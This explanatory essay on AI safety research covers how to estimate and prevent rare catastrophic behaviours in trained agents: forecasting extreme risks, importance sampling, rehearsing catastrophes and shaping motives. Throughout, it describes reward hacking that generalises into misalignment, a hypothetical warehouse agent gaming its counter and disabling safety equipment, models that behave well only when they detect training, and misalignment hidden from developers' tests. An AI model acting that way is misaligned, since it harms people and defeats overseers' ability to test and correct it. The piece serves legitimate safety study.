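Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence as a proxy for the behaviour.

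The deployments in these tests were at most 1,000 times larger than the test sets, and their inputs came from the same source. The method also needs risk to rise smoothly from ordinary inputs to extreme ones. Suppose the warehouse model considers disabling the safety equipment only when a particular fault message appears, and no test shift includes it. The ten highest risks would then have other causes, and extending the line would not reveal the danger.

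### Estimating events too rare to sample

Another approach is *importance sampling*, which draws samples from an altered policy that produces the behaviour more often and then corrects for the alteration:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here $P$ is the probability of sample $x_i$ under the real policy, $Q$ is its probability under the altered one, and $h$ is 1 if the sample is dangerous and 0 otherwise. Suppose the real policy carries out the warehouse's bad sequence once in 10 million shifts and the altered one does so once in 10. In only 1,000 shifts, the altered policy carries it out about 100 times. Each case is counted as one millionth, so the estimate is $100 \times 10^{-6} / 1{,}000$, or 1 in 10 million.

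Angell and colleagues made a language model more likely to give harmful answers by adding a vector to its internal activations. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights and a second model to judge which answers are harmful. They tested it only on single answers, not on long tasks.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied much rarer events, with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They fed random inputs to small language models and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. They established the true probabilities with 4.3 billion samples, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

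Importance sampling did best. Both versions tested search for inputs that raise the target token's score. The second-best method doesn't need to find any examples of the rare event. It splits the model's final activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them in every possible way, so that 65,536 real samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Although this second method was less accurate, Wu and Hilton think methods like it are worth developing, because searching for an example can be infeasible. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A dangerous behaviour that only a password-like input triggers would be just as hard to find by searching.

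Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the searching methods often found no examples of the rarest events and estimated their probability as zero. This error is dangerous in a safety test because it makes a rare behaviour look impossible. Their own method splits the event into levels and multiplies the chances of getting from each level to the next. For example, it can estimate a one-in-a-billion event as nine successive one-in-ten events, much as intermediate rewards split up a long search. This method was less biased than the recombining method, which tends to overestimate the rarest events. But the recombining method did better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, as a test for catastrophes probably should. Both papers tested models with at most four layers on single-token events, whereas the warehouse's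 bad sequence takes 12 decisions.

### Rehearsing catastrophes in training

A dangerous behaviour that training never reaches is also one that training never teaches the agent to avoid. *Online Learning 2*, a post about an idea of the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, proposes letting the agent cause catastrophes in a training phase where they are simulated or human overseers merely evaluate them. The agent chooses among $K$ ways of behaving, and the payoff of each is

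$$M = R - \frac{C}{\tau}$$

where $R$ is the ordinary reward, $C$ is the risk of catastrophe, and $\tau$ is a very small number that expresses how little risk the designers will accept. At the end of the phase, the agent has to settle on a behaviour that almost never causes a catastrophe.

If the agent practises only on ordinary situations, it needs an enormous number of steps, because the dangerous situations hardly ever come up. Taylor's idea is to practise on a guess about which situations are dangerous. The guess has to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives each situation at least $1/a$ of its true share of the catastrophes. The number of steps needed is then proportional to the second expression below instead of the first:

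$$\frac{K\,(b + 1/\tau)^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{K\,(b + a(\epsilon + b))^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

Here $b$ is the maximum ordinary reward, $\epsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall in payoff, and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of missing that target. With $b = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\tau$ at one in a million and $a = 1{,}000$, the second expression is about 825,000 times smaller. Even with a fairly poor guess, an agent could avoid most of the work. *Online Learning 3*, a sequel, considers a $\tau$ of about $10^{-20}$ and caps the penalty for a catastrophe, because learning would otherwise take impossibly long.

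In the warehouse, the designers could simulate shifts in which the agent is one choice away from disabling the equipment, and penalise that choice. They would have to think of the equipment in advance and measure harm separately from the counter. If they rehearsed the sequence with the counter as the only reward, they would teach the agent to carry it out. *Online Learning 2* acknowledges that a good guess may be very hard to find, and that the method fails if the agent can escape from the simulation.

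For catastrophes that can't be rehearsed, Plaut et al. (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, an algorithm that doesn't keep asking at a steady rate is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn by standard methods, the agent can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's.

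### How an untrained behaviour can appear in use

The simplest reason a behaviour might appear only after training is that a deployed system may run for many more episodes, so a sequence that was effectively unreachable in training can become likely. Wu and Hilton also point out that the inputs may change, sometimes because an attacker chooses them. A deceptive model might even behave well only when it detects signs that it is in training, so good behaviour in any number of training episodes would not be reassuring.

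Deployment can also offer options that training lacked, such as the control panel missing from the simulator. These are especially dangerous if the system has learned milder exploits that lead it to look for more. Suppose the warehouse model learns in the simulator to send one box past the counter repeatedly. If this makes it more willing to raise the reading by any means, it might plan to disable the safety equipment in one of every 10,000 shifts instead of one in 10 million. The result would never appear in the simulator. In 100 million shifts in the real warehouse, the model would disable the equipment about 2,800 times if it made each required choice with probability 0.9.

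There is some evidence that exploits generalise in this way. In Anthropic's study of reward hacking (MacDiarmid et al.), models that learned to exploit their training environments also became misaligned in tests of other behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that misalignment clearly increased when models began to exploit their rewards, but not in runs where they never learned to. This is a correlation, but the timing suggests that learning the exploits contributed to the misalignment.

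A capable system could also work out a long plan for a task it has never practised. Models have completed AISI's simulated attacks, which shows that the length of a sequence alone is no longer much of a barrier, although AISI gave those models their objective.

### The case that unrewarded behaviour stays rare

The opposing argument is that if training has never reinforced a behaviour, it hasn't made the agent better at it, and the behaviour's probability can change only as a side effect of learning other things. In the warehouse, learning ordinary work usually makes the bad sequence rarer. Turner's argument that an agent might deliberately avoid a reward that would change its aims gives another reason to expect the sequence to stay rare.

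This argument is strong for a small network that starts from random weights, because there is no reason to expect it to produce an arbitrary 12-step code that it has never been rewarded for. In *Shallow Beliefs*, misalignment did not rise in the runs where models never learned to exploit their rewards, which also fits the argument.

The argument is weaker for a language model, which may have learned in pretraining how to carry out the steps and may have learned a general aim that the sequence serves. If training has rewarded the skills and the aim, the model could carry out the sequence without ever having been rewarded for it. Training that never reaches the sequence also neither rewards nor penalises it, so whatever inclination the model had at the start may remain.

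### Shaping the motives that training explores

If exploits lead to worse behaviour by changing a model's motives, developers might be able to protect those motives even when they fail to prevent every exploit. Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, distinguish *action exploration*, which concerns what a model does, from *motivation exploration*, which concerns why it acts that way and how it sees itself. They define motives as high-level features of the model that shape its behaviour across many situations, and do not claim that it has feelings.

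A reward usually depends on actions alone, so it can't distinguish between two motives that lead to the same actions. For example, a warehouse model might send a box round the loop because it thinks its task is to test the counter, or because it wants a high reading and doesn't care how it gets one. It earns the same reward either way, but a model with the second motive is probably more likely to disable the safety equipment in a real warehouse.

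The methods Riché and colleagues list include discarding episodes that show bad motives, steering the model's internal activations, and giving the model a way to report tasks it could exploit. They also list the *inoculation prompt*, an instruction used during training that presents exploiting the reward as acceptable in that setting. The model can then learn the exploit without learning to see itself as a cheat. Riché and colleagues argue that because such methods don't stop the model from earning reward, training puts less pressure on it to get around them.

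The evidence so far comes mainly from experiments designed for other purposes. Inoculation prompts have changed how models behave in new situations even when their behaviour in training stayed the same. In other experiments, training on correct answers still increased reward hacking when the reasoning behind them was about exploits. Riché and colleagues call this evidence "suggestive rather than decisive" because none of it separates the effect of motives from the effect of actions. They also warn that a model might learn to describe its motives as good while acting on others. A commenter on *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* suggests storing the part of each update that affects the model's character in a separate component, which developers could monitor during training and discard afterwards.

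*Shallow Beliefs* reports that models trained with inoculation prompts ended up about as well aligned as models that had never learned to exploit their rewards. The paper also describes training a model on artificial documents to convince it that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model came to express this belief much more often, even when presented with arguments against it, but it still became misaligned when it learned to exploit rewards. A model's statements about its motives are therefore a weak test of whether an intervention has worked.

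*Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide misalignment so that it appears only in certain contexts. An intervention may therefore seem successful because the developers' tests never include those contexts. If so, developers can't use even a million clean episodes to bound how often the model would misbehave in those contexts.
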